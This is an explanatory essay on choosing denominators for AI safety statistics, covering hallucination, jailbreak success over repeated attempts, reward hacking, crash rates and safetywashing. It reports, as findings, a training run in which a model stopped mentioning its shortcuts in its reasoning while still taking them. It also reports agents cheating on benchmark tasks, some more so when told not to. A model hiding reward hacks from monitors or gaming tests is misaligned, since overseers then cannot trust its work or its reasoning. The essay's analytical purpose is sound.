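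In fall 2026 the lowest hallucination rates on the test were 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Multiplying a hallucination rate by the share of questions a model didn't get right gives its wrong answers per question asked. The table below shows this figure for three models from the original paper, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), and for two newer models whose missing figures were derived from their net scores. The last column ignores partly right answers.

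| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong per question | Wrong per answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 69% | 22% | 24% |

GPT-5's hallucination rate was three times Claude 4.5 Haiku's because Haiku answered far fewer questions. When either model did answer, it was wrong slightly more than half the time. Haiku and Fable 5.1 made the same number of false statements per question, although Fable was given a newer version of the test without the easiest questions.

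The hallucination rate is useful to a developer who wants to know whether training has taught a model to decline questions it can't answer correctly. Wrong answers per question is the better measure for someone who will ask a fixed set of questions, and wrong answers per answer given is better for someone deciding whether to believe an answer. A model that declines everything scores a perfect 0% on both the hallucination rate and wrong answers per question, so those two measures should be reported with the share of questions answered correctly.

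Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that tests with no penalty for wrong answers encourage models to attempt every question. Its net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. With this penalty, Carbon beats Fable 5.1 by 54 to 46. Fable scores higher if the penalty is less than about half a point.

Writers easily get the denominator wrong. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by total answers, but gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. These add up to 142%, so they can't be shares of the same total. The correct denominator is the 46% of questions that the model didn't answer correctly. It gave wrong answers to 88% of those, or about 40% of all questions.

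"Hallucination rate" can also refer to different measures. OpenAI reports rates of about 1% to 4% for its gpt-5-thinking model on three tests of long factual writing, compared with the 81% for GPT-5 above. Because the measures differ, plotting these figures as one trend would show a large change that did not happen.

### Google's shortcut figures

A conditional share also doesn't show how the total has changed. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Readers could mistake this rise in the share for a more than threefold rise in the number of unmentioned shortcuts.

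That would follow only if the total number of shortcuts stayed the same. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the relevant passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which makes clear that the percentages are shares of all "reward hacks" (shortcuts that earn a good grade without doing the task as intended). Starting from 100 shortcuts, the possibilities are:

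| | Mentioned | Unmentioned | Change in unmentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 89 | 11 | |
| If mentioned shortcuts fell by 61% | 35 | 20 | 1.8 times |
| If the total stayed the same | 64 | 36 | 3.3 times |
| If the total rose by 26% | 80 | 46 | 4.1 times |

The 1.8-fold increase follows from the announcement's wording. In the quoted passage, however, the 61% fall is in the frequency of hacking-related terms, not the number of shortcuts, and features of the solutions associated with reward hacking rose by 26%. If those features track the total number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled and mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. This reading is the best supported because it relies on what the model did, though the features are only an indirect sign of shortcuts.

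In a comparable run where the penalty did not act directly on the reasoning, Google found that the use of hacking-related terms stayed roughly constant. This supports the explanation that the penalty kept the model from mentioning hacking in its reasoning. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, so the figures are weak evidence of how often Gemini 4 takes shortcuts.

### One attempt and many attempts

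An attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which a tester gets a model to misbehave. The two denominators give the same rate when the tester makes one attempt per case, but can give different rates when the tester makes several.

As with retries at ordinary tasks, if each attempt has probability p of succeeding, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At 1% per attempt, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts. But this holds only if every request carries the same risk. Suppose a test has 100 harmful requests, and the average success rate on one attempt is 1% in each row below.

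| How the risk is spread | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on every request | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 10% on ten requests, 0% on the rest | 1% | 7% | 10% |
| 100% on one request, 0% on the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% |

When risk varies between requests, an analyst has to apply the formula to each request and average the results. Because each extra attempt adds less than the one before, uneven risks always give a lower figure than equal risks with the same average. Applying the formula to the average risk therefore gives an upper limit.

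In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) collected 49 replies to each of 100 requests under each of 49 settings of two Llama 2 models. The one-attempt failure rate stayed near 20% under most settings, while the share of requests with at least one failure in 49 attempts varied much more. Some settings gave many previously safe requests a small chance of failure while making other requests safer, a change that a chart of one-attempt rates would not show.

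On a different set of 160 requests, an earlier evaluation found that Llama 2 7B failed 31% of the time on one attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the model failed on 83% of those requests at least once in 50 attempts. The comparison is rough because the settings differed. But if every request had carried the same 31% risk on each attempt, the model would have failed at least once on practically all of them, so some requests were clearly much less likely than others to produce a failure.

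Two attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities, with the same number of attempts and the same rule for success, and the test measures those quantities accurately. One published comparison fails the first condition. It reported 89% success for a new attack and 31% for an older one, but the new attack had 392 attempts at each request and the older one had a single attempt. With 392 attempts, a method with a 1% chance of success on every attempt at every request will succeed on 98% of requests.

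Newer models' failure rates also depend on whether failures are counted per attempt or per case. Gray Swan (2025), an AI security company, reported 62,000 successful attacks in 1.8 million attempts during a public competition against 22 models, or 3.4% per attempt. Towards AI's *Actual status of AI agents safety* reports that nearly all the agents in that competition failed within 10 to 100 attempts. The two results are compatible. If every attempt had an independent 3.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one failure would be 29% after 10 attempts and 97% after 100.

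Towards AI also lists success rates for four categories of misbehavior, ranging from 7.0% to 17.1%. An overall rate can't be lower than the lowest rate among its parts, so these figures and the 3.4% can't come from the same counts of successes and attempts.

Failure rates can also be calculated per participant. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results that launched in December 2026, lists 157,308 successes in 5.7 million attempts against 26 models, or 2.8% per attempt. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants (26%) ever succeeded. If every participant had the same 2.8% chance on each attempt, 94% of those who tried 100 times would have succeeded at least once. Skill or persistence must therefore have been concentrated in the minority who succeeded, who averaged 133 successes each.

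The right number of attempts per test case depends on how many an attacker can realistically make. One attempt is a reasonable standard for a casual user, while a company that suspends accounts after several suspicious requests might choose ten. Models that anyone can download need a much larger number, because nobody can limit the attempts. Publishing the success rate for each test case at several numbers of attempts would let readers choose for themselves.

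### Expert hours

Testers at the UK's AISI have, with enough effort, found a way around the safeguards of every system they have tested. The success rate with unlimited attempts is therefore 100% for all of these systems, so it can't show whether safeguards are improving. The time experts need to get around the safeguards can still show improvement because it has no upper limit.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. That time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement, according to the UK government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The announcement summarizes AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by AISI researcher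 Davies (2025), gives times of 10 minutes and 7 hours for some models released six months apart.

A single search time is a noisy measurement. Suppose an expert has the same small chance of success in every minute. The time to the first success then follows an exponential distribution, and if two models are equally hard to break, the chance that the second takes at least r times as long as the first is

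1/(1 + r).

With one search per model, the probability of a threefold difference arising by chance is 25%, so a small improvement could easily be luck. For a 40-fold difference, the probability is about 2.4%, so the AISI result is too large to dismiss as chance even in the worst case, where it rests on one search per model.

The improvement between generations may still not apply to safeguards in general. Davies reports that experts needed 5 hours to bypass safeguards against biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content. This 30-fold difference between subjects is almost as large as the improvement between generations. A developer can raise the headline figure by protecting only the subject that testers measure.

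Expert hours also depend on the experts' skill. If they improve, search times will fall even when the safeguards haven't changed. Having the same team retest an older model would reveal this. The measure also covers only the time taken to find a jailbreak. Once someone has shared a universal jailbreak, the next person may need only minutes. Expert hours are therefore better for estimating how much effort a skilled attacker needs, and the success rate of ordinary users is better for estimating how often a model gives harmful help.

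### Relative and absolute reductions

When attackers can retry, how much it helps to cut an attack success rate from 2% to 1% depends on how the developer did it. Suppose every request in a test has a 2% chance of success per attempt. One fix halves that chance for all requests, while another makes attacks on half the requests always fail and leaves the rest at 2%.

| | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
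|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2% | 87% | nearly 100% |
| Half the risk on every request | 1% | 63% | 99% |
| No risk on half the requests | 1% | 43% | 50% |

The two fixes get the same score on a one-attempt test. Against an attacker who tries 500 times, the first is almost worthless, while the second still halves the number of requests that succeed. But if each attempt costs the attacker money, the first fix has some value because it doubles the average number of attempts needed from 50 to 100.

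The average can also hide models that got worse. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 leading models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, with and without instructions not to cheat. The strictest instructions cut the overall tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, a fall of 24.5 points or 74%. But the number of models that passed a task by cheating fell less sharply, from 21 to eight, and four models cheated more when told not to. The 74% reduction would mislead a company that uses only one of those four models.

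### Runs, scenarios and actions

Kouremetis also found that 37.1% of passes under ordinary instructions involved cheating, and contrasts this with two earlier results. NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of logs from the same benchmark, and a study called Meerkat had found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Only the Meerkat figure is also a share of passes. Models passed 41.5% of Kouremetis's runs and solved 26.1% without cheating, so they passed 15.4% of all runs by cheating. That is about 50 times the NIST rate, whereas the 37.1% figure is more than 120 times it.

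The large remaining difference could come from the choice of models or from better detection. NIST warns that its figures show what its current tool detected, not how often any model cheats.

For long tasks, an analyst also has to choose between counting whole runs and counting single actions. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute used an automated monitor that labels both. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of cheating at each action, it will cheat at least once in about 5% of runs that last 50 actions and about 39% of runs that last 500. The rate per run can therefore rise as developers give agents longer jobs, even if the chance of cheating at each action hasn't changed. The rate per run matters to someone who assigns whole jobs, but the rate per action is better for judging whether training has made the agent more honest.

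Gray Swan's tracker reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios. Astra can't have cheated in 0.8% of 25 scenarios, since one scenario is 4% of the total.

The average doesn't show how widespread the cheating is. Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% could mean that it always cheats in two scenarios and never in the others, or that it cheats in 8% of runs in all 25. A company could avoid the problem by keeping the model away from two kinds of work in the first case, but not in the second. Publishing the share of scenarios with any cheating would help, but that share rises with the number of runs, because rare failures have more chances to appear. Faisal reports that Gray Swan repeats each variant of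 a scenario five times, so behavior that occurs in 8% of runs would show up in only about a third of the variants.

The average also gives every scenario equal weight. If users assign one kind of task a hundred times as often as another, the failure rate they experience could be far from the published one. Estimating the rate users experience requires data on real use.

### Changing tests and graders

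Testers often replace questions as models improve. When Artificial Analysis removed the questions that nearly every model could answer, most models' net scores fell, although the models hadn't changed. Suppose the successor in the opening example loses 20 questions it had answered correctly. Its wrong answers per question rise from 12% to 15%, and its net score falls from 68 to 60. Its hallucination rate stays at 60% because the deleted questions were never in that rate's denominator. The conditional rate can therefore be steadier when only the easy questions change.

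Some tests also count harmless behavior as a failure. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 supposedly harmful requests in the Llama evaluation and found that many were harmless, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, complying with only one would clearly break OpenAI's rules. On such a test, a model appears less safe when it stops refusing reasonable requests.

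Errors by the grader can create differences too. Let α be the true failure rate, t the share of real failures that the grader catches, and f the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. The expected measured rate is

tα + f(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each fail half the time and a grader classifies about 80% of each model's replies correctly, yet the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. The grader catches 76% of the first model's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless replies. For the second model, it catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless replies. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case in which two graders often misclassified Claude 2.1's particular way of being safe as harmful, an error they rarely made with other models.

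False alarms distort the measured failure rate most when failures are rare. Suppose a grader catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 3% of harmless replies. If the true failure rate falls from 2% to 1%, the measured rate falls from 4.7% to 3.9%, which hides most of the relative improvement. If the tester also switches to a grader that wrongly flags only 1% of harmless replies, the measured rate falls to 1.9%, and the improvement looks larger than it was. Scoring the older model's stored replies with the new grader would separate the model's improvement from the effect of changing graders, and having people grade a sample would help estimate how many errors the new grader still makes.

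New attacks are a harder problem because attackers and developers both learn. Suppose a tester runs two models against both last year's attacks and this year's.

| | Last year's attacks | This year's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 20% | 30% |
| This year's model | 2% | 15% |

With last year's attacks, the success rate has fallen by 90%. This comparison shows whether the developer has fixed known weaknesses, but some of the fall may come from training on those particular attacks. With this year's attacks, the success rate has halved, and this is a fairer test of resistance to attacks that neither developer had prepared for. Testing each model only against the attacks of its own time gives a fall from 20% to 15%, which is closest to what users experienced. A tester who keeps only the two results published at the time can't tell whether safeguards improved modestly or improved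 a lot but were partly offset by better attacks.

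## Choosing the denominator for harm from deployed systems

Laboratory tests measure how often a model fails under conditions the tester chose. The harm a released system does also depends on its exposure, the amount of use in which a failure could have happened. Analysts measure exposure in messages, users, hours or miles, and can report total harms, harms per use or harms per person. For example, a chatbot might become safer while its use triples.

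| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 20 million | +100% |
| Uses | 1 billion | 3 billion | +200% |
| Harms per million uses | 5 | 3 | −40% |
| Total harms | 5,000 | 9,000 | +80% |
| Harms per million users | 500 | 450 | −10% |

The total rises by 80% because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. A crisis line helping the people affected needs that number. A developer comparing two versions of the model needs the rate per use, since growth in use is not evidence of how the model behaves. A parent deciding whether a child should have the app needs the rate per person, which also reflects how heavily people use it. If the chatbot had kept its 10 million users and each had used it three times as much, the rate per person would have risen by 80% too.

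### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often signs of serious distress appear per weekly user and per message. The last column below multiplies the per-user rates by the 800 million weekly users that the Australian Psychological Society cites.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
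|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people fall into more than one category, so adding the rows would count them more than once. The suicide rate for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the rate for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

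For psychosis and mania, the two rates imply that the average flagged user sends one flagged message for every seven messages of any kind that the average user sends. If the average user sent 35 messages a week, the average flagged user would send five flagged messages. The message rate would roughly halve if everyone doubled their total messages by adding ones about unrelated topics, such as spreadsheets, even if nobody's health had improved. The user rate instead depends on the length of the period measured. Over four weeks, it would stay at 0.07% if the same people showed signs every week, but approach 0.28% if different people did each week.

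These figures all count people whom a bad reply from ChatGPT could hurt, which is closer to a measure of exposure than of harm. Estimating harm also requires knowing how often the replies were bad. For real conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI reports only that this rate fell by an estimated 65%, not the rate itself. The new model's 91% score on a test of such conversations can't supply the missing rate, because OpenAI chose the test cases for their difficulty.

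As in safety tests, false alarms matter most when real cases are rare. If the true share of users in distress were 0.05%, wrongly flagging another 0.02% would raise the measured share to 0.07%. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change as its methods improve, so a lower figure next year wouldn't necessarily mean fewer users were in distress.

OpenAI doesn't compare its 0.15% figure with the rate in the general population, and such a comparison is difficult. Suppose a survey finds that 3% of adults had suicidal thoughts in the past year. If each episode lasts one week, about 0.06% of adults have such thoughts in any given week. If each lasts ten weeks, the figure is 0.6%. OpenAI's rate could therefore be more than twice the population's or a quarter of it. Many people also never tell a chatbot about thoughts they would report in a survey. Even if a matched comparison showed a higher rate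 among users, it wouldn't show that ChatGPT caused the difference, because people in distress may be more likely to use it.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts weekly users at more than 900 million but gives no new rates. Applying the October rates to 900 million users gives 630,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.35 million with signs of suicidal planning. Both counts are an eighth higher than in October, entirely because the number of users grew. A fair comparison group would also have to match ChatGPT's users in age. OpenAI released its first report on teen use in October 2026, according to Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026).

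### Incident counts

For AI as a whole, the usual evidence is a count of incidents. Stanford University's AI Index draws on two collections, the AI Incident Database, in which editors gather public reports of harm, and a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which finds incidents in news articles. Such a count is roughly

uses × harms per use × share of harms that reach the collection.

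Press attention and the definition of an incident both affect the last term. Suppose that over two years use doubles and harms per use halve, while journalists cover twice the share of harms and a wider definition adds another 25% to the count. The count then rises 2.5-fold (2 × 0.5 × 2 × 1.25), even though harms per use have halved. If journalists instead covered a smaller share of harms, the count could fall while harms per use rose.

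Nobody has agreed on a denominator, largely because the incidents differ so much. It makes sense to count robotaxi crashes per mile, bad chatbot advice per message, and wrongful arrests based on face recognition per search. But companies rarely publish these usage figures, and nobody can measure how much people use models on their own computers. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) therefore treats incident reports as a way to notice problems, and studies that adjust for exposure as stronger evidence for comparisons.

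Even compulsory reporting can leave out the denominator. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, but not the miles driven. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contacts. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22% of 736 reported crashes. NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reporting in June 2025, so its crash count could drop sharply without any change in how the cars drive.

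Some researchers have supplied the missing denominator themselves. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) uses mileage milestones published by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, as the measure of exposure in an insurance calculation. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by December 2025 and 271.3 million by June 2026. More than a third of its driving therefore took place in those six months, and if its crash rate per mile had stayed constant, more than a third of its crashes would have too.

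*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars and people, which requires no mileage data. This lets it include companies that keep their mileage secret, but it can't show whether any of them crashes less. A larger share of one crash type also doesn't mean a higher rate. In Waymo's own figures, rear-end collisions make up about 48% of its injury crashes, compared with 17% for human drivers, yet they happen to Waymo cars about half as often per mile. Their share is higher because Waymo's rates for other crash types are even further below the human rates.

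### Tesla's crash rates, adjusted

Tesla has published quarterly figures for the distance its cars travel between crashes, with and without Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while a driver supervises. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, converted the figures for July 2018 to March 2021 into crashes per 100 million miles and adjusted them in two steps. The averages below are calculated from his quarterly rates and his estimate for age.

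| | Autopilot | Active safety features only | Autopilot's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's figures | 27.6 | 48.7 | 43% |
| Adjusted for road type | 44.6 | 49.4 | 10% |
| Adjusted for road type and owner age | 49.5 | 54.8 | 10% |

Road type matters because drivers mostly used Autopilot on freeways, where crashes are less frequent. Freeways made up 93% of Autopilot miles, 30% of other Tesla miles and 28% of miles in a national driving study, in which cars crashed 2.01 times as often per mile on other roads. To estimate what Autopilot's rate would be on the national mix of roads, Goodall in effect multiplied it by

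(0.28 + 0.72 × 2.01) / (0.93 + 0.07 × 2.01) = 1.61.

The multiplier for driving without Autopilot is only 1.01, so most of the gap disappears. Autopilot's adjusted rate was higher in two of the eleven quarters.

Tesla owners are concentrated in age groups with few crashes. Adjusting for the age mix of all licensed drivers raises their crash rates with and without Autopilot by about 11% each. Autopilot's relative advantage doesn't change, because Goodall assumes the same owners in both cases. Age matters for comparing Teslas with other cars, which Goodall couldn't do directly because Tesla's definition of a crash was unclear.

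The 10% figure is sensitive to the estimate of how much more dangerous other roads are than freeways. If they were 2.33 times as dangerous instead of 2.01 times, Autopilot's advantage would disappear. Using only the severe crashes in the national study gives a ratio of 1.83 and an advantage of 15%. Using only crashes in which an airbag deployed, which is close to Tesla's own definition, gives a ratio of 0.9 and an advantage of 47%, but the national study contains only about nine such crashes. Goodall's adjustment is good evidence that road type could explain most of Autopilot's apparent benefit, but only weak evidence of how much benefit remains after accounting for it.

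Tesla later changed its categories as well. Goodall (2024), in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*, found that in January 2023 the company merged its two non-Autopilot categories, driving with and without active safety features, and revised its old figures. For the first quarter of 2021, this raised Autopilot's advantage from 51% over driving with active safety features to 79% over the merged category. The merged crash rate should have stayed near the rate with active safety features, since most drivers leave them on. Instead, in 8 of 11 quarters it was higher than both of the original rates, which is impossible for a weighted average of the same data. Goodall suggests that Tesla reclassified crashes or left some data out, but nobody outside the company can check, because Tesla publishes neither crash counts nor miles.

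### Waymo's human benchmark

Waymo does publish both. Its first peer-reviewed comparison of this kind covered 7.1 million miles and found 55% fewer crashes reported to the police than for human drivers, and 80% fewer crashes with any injury. A later one, also peer-reviewed, covered 56.7 million miles and separated eleven types of crash. Waymo now applies the same methods to all its driverless miles through June 2026:

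| Crashed vehicles per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The human-driver benchmark comes from police records and traffic estimates for the same areas, excluding freeways, and is weighted toward the neighborhoods where Waymo's cars drive most. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers involves two cars whose miles are both in the denominator. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with the first figure would inflate its crash rate relative to human drivers by about 70%.

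People also fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo divides the human injury rate by 0.68. Without that correction the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%. Waymo leaves the other two benchmarks uncorrected, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

Location makes a bigger difference. Waymo's injury rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67) and Phoenix (0.56), but the human benchmarks are 6.71 and 1.95, so the reductions are 90% and 71%. Moving more of its driving to San Francisco would therefore increase Waymo's overall percentage reduction even if its cars became no safer.

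Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) checked the result by removing Waymo's minor crashes instead of adding unreported crashes to the human total. They counted 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, which is 68% below the human rate of 4.06. Their human injury crash rate for the San Francisco area is 1.27 per million miles, about a fifth of Waymo's benchmark. The correction for unreported crashes explains a small part of that difference, and most of the rest probably arises because they included the whole urban area. Even compared with the IIHS's lower human rate, Waymo's cars have about half as many injury crashes per mile, based on Waymo's own rate of 0.67.

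Teoh and colleagues also point out that nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This supports Waymo's estimate of the overall benefit, but the injury rate alone is still lower partly because some cars were empty.

These results don't extend to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Waymo crashed less often per mile than human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, while Cruise, then its rival, crashed more often. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo now volunteers its driverless mileage, so the other companies' crash rates can't be known.

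### Professional drivers and extra traffic

Robotaxis mostly compete with taxis, so a comparison with all drivers may be too easy a test. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* announced a July 2026 study that compared Waymo's national record with that of New York's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts. The study found that Waymo had 67% fewer injury crashes per mile, but 1.5 times the rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

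The second result rested on three Waymo crashes in 220 million miles and 16 for-hire crashes in 1.75 billion. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have matched the taxis'. Worse, as City Journal pointed out, the two sources defined serious injury differently. Across all New York traffic there were about 13 crashes with death or serious injury for every fatal one, but for the for-hire fleet the ratio was almost 1 to 1. At the citywide ratio, the fleet would have had about 190 such crashes, and Waymo's rate would be an eighth of the fleet's. The researchers have since retracted their safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data, according to an editor's note on Nessen's *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (2026). Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* now describes Waymo's early record as encouraging but still calls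 for a comparison with professional drivers. That comparison is reasonable, and it will require consistent definitions and far more miles.

A city also has to consider total harm. Streetsblog (2026) objects that Waymo hasn't shown that it gets people out of their own cars, and that total driving in San Francisco has risen. Waymo replies that it would have to increase overall traffic by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes. That isn't quite right, because the net effect depends on how much human driving each robotaxi mile replaces. At Waymo's current injury rate, 100 robotaxi miles reduce injury crashes only if they replace at least 18 miles of human driving. Robotaxis easily meet that condition when they replace taxis, but not when they replace subway trips.

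### Applying the method to chatbots

A company reporting on a chatbot could borrow several of these practices. It should choose a denominator that matches the risk. If a model's safeguards weaken in long conversations, for example, the company should count only long conversations, because including many short ones would lower the rate, just as freeway miles lowered Autopilot's. The comparison group should resemble the users in age and country, and should reflect what they would otherwise have done, such as searching the web or not asking anyone. The company should also publish counts and denominators separately, as Waymo does, so that outsiders can apply different definitions.

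### Events too rare to compare

If each use carries an independent risk r of a harmful event, the chance of seeing no events in n uses is (1 − r)ⁿ, or about e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so a count of zero is compatible with a rate of up to about 3/n at the 95% confidence level. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Teoh and colleagues found no deaths in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles. By the rule of three, the true rate could have been as high as 0.06 fatal crashes per million miles, almost three times the human rate of 0.022 in the same study. Ruling out the human rate would have taken about 136 million miles without a death. By 220 million miles, Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes, although City Journal reports that Waymo wasn't blamed for either. The human rate would predict about five fatal crashes over that distance, and chance alone would produce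 two or fewer about 14% of the time. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to report on deaths separately.

Zipper's (2026) *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* conflicts with The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, which cites reductions in harm of 80% to 90%. The evidence favors The Argument on injuries in the cities where Waymo operates, but Zipper's title is still accurate for deaths.

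A chatbot company that reviews a million randomly chosen conversations and finds no serious harm can rule out rates above about 3 per million. If 900 million people each have one conversation a week, there could still be as many as 2,700 serious harms a week, or 5,400 if the reviewers would recognize only half of them.

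## Comparing safety gains with capability gains

A failure rate can fall because a developer's safety work succeeded or because the newer model is more capable. A model that knows more medicine will give fewer dangerous answers about drug doses, even if nobody trained it to be careful. Patients benefit either way, but a funder or regulator who wants to know whether safety research is working has to separate the two causes.

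### Safety tests that measure capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how closely safety scores follow general capability. They collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks and rescaled them so that each benchmark had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to weight the 12 scores so that their sum varied as much as possible between models. This sum was each model's capability score and accounted for 71% of the variation in the benchmark scores. In a separate analysis of 27 base models (models not trained as assistants), the figure was 78%.

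They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each of about two dozen safety measures, all arranged so that a higher score is safer. A correlation of 1 means that ranking the models by capability and by safety gives the same order, and −1 means that one order is the reverse of the other.

| Safety measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Questions for research on supervising stronger AI (QuALITY, GPQA) | 0.89, 0.78 |
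| Knowledge of ethics (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Human preference (MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena) | 0.79, 0.62 |
| Calibration error | 0.20 |
| Bias (three benchmarks) | −0.37 to 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (three attacks) | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Avoiding harmful or power-seeking choices in games (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.53 to −0.46 |
| Not telling users what they want to hear (sycophancy) | −0.67 |
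| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons (WMDP) | −0.88 to −0.81 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so the safety measures at the top of the table correlated with capability about as strongly as capability tests do with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks largely measure capability, which lets a company present a bigger model as a safety advance, a practice they call "safetywashing". The measure in the bottom row correlates negatively with capability almost by definition, since a model loses points for answering correctly.

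Two measures of the same property can correlate very differently with accuracy. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The direct measure of calibration error had a correlation of 0.20 with accuracy, but the Brier score, which researchers also use for calibration, had a correlation of 0.96. For a single answer, the Brier score is the squared difference between the model's confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time averages 0.24, while one that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time averages 0.09. Lower is better, so the second model appears better calibrated, although both are perfectly calibrated.

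A high correlation shows that capability could explain a rise in a safety score, but not that it did. Companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on safety training, which would produce a correlation even if capability had no effect. Rank correlations also don't measure the size of differences between scores, so a benchmark can correlate strongly with capability even if its scores barely change.

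### Evidence from newer models

The 2024 results have held up well for tests of knowledge. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Scores on ethics benchmarks again correlated with capability, while scores on privacy and unsafe-behavior benchmarks had a strong negative correlation with it. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

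The evidence on bias is less settled. Desai and colleagues found that bias benchmarks correlated more strongly with capability tests than with each other. The accuracy score of BBQ, often the only bias result in commercial model releases, behaved more like a reasoning test. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of questions. In the 2024 study, capability had a correlation of −0.37 with scores on BBQ's ambiguous questions and 0.77 with scores on the version that supplies enough information to answer.

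Capability seems to matter less for how models behave under pressure. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safety. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on the average harm score, where higher is safer.

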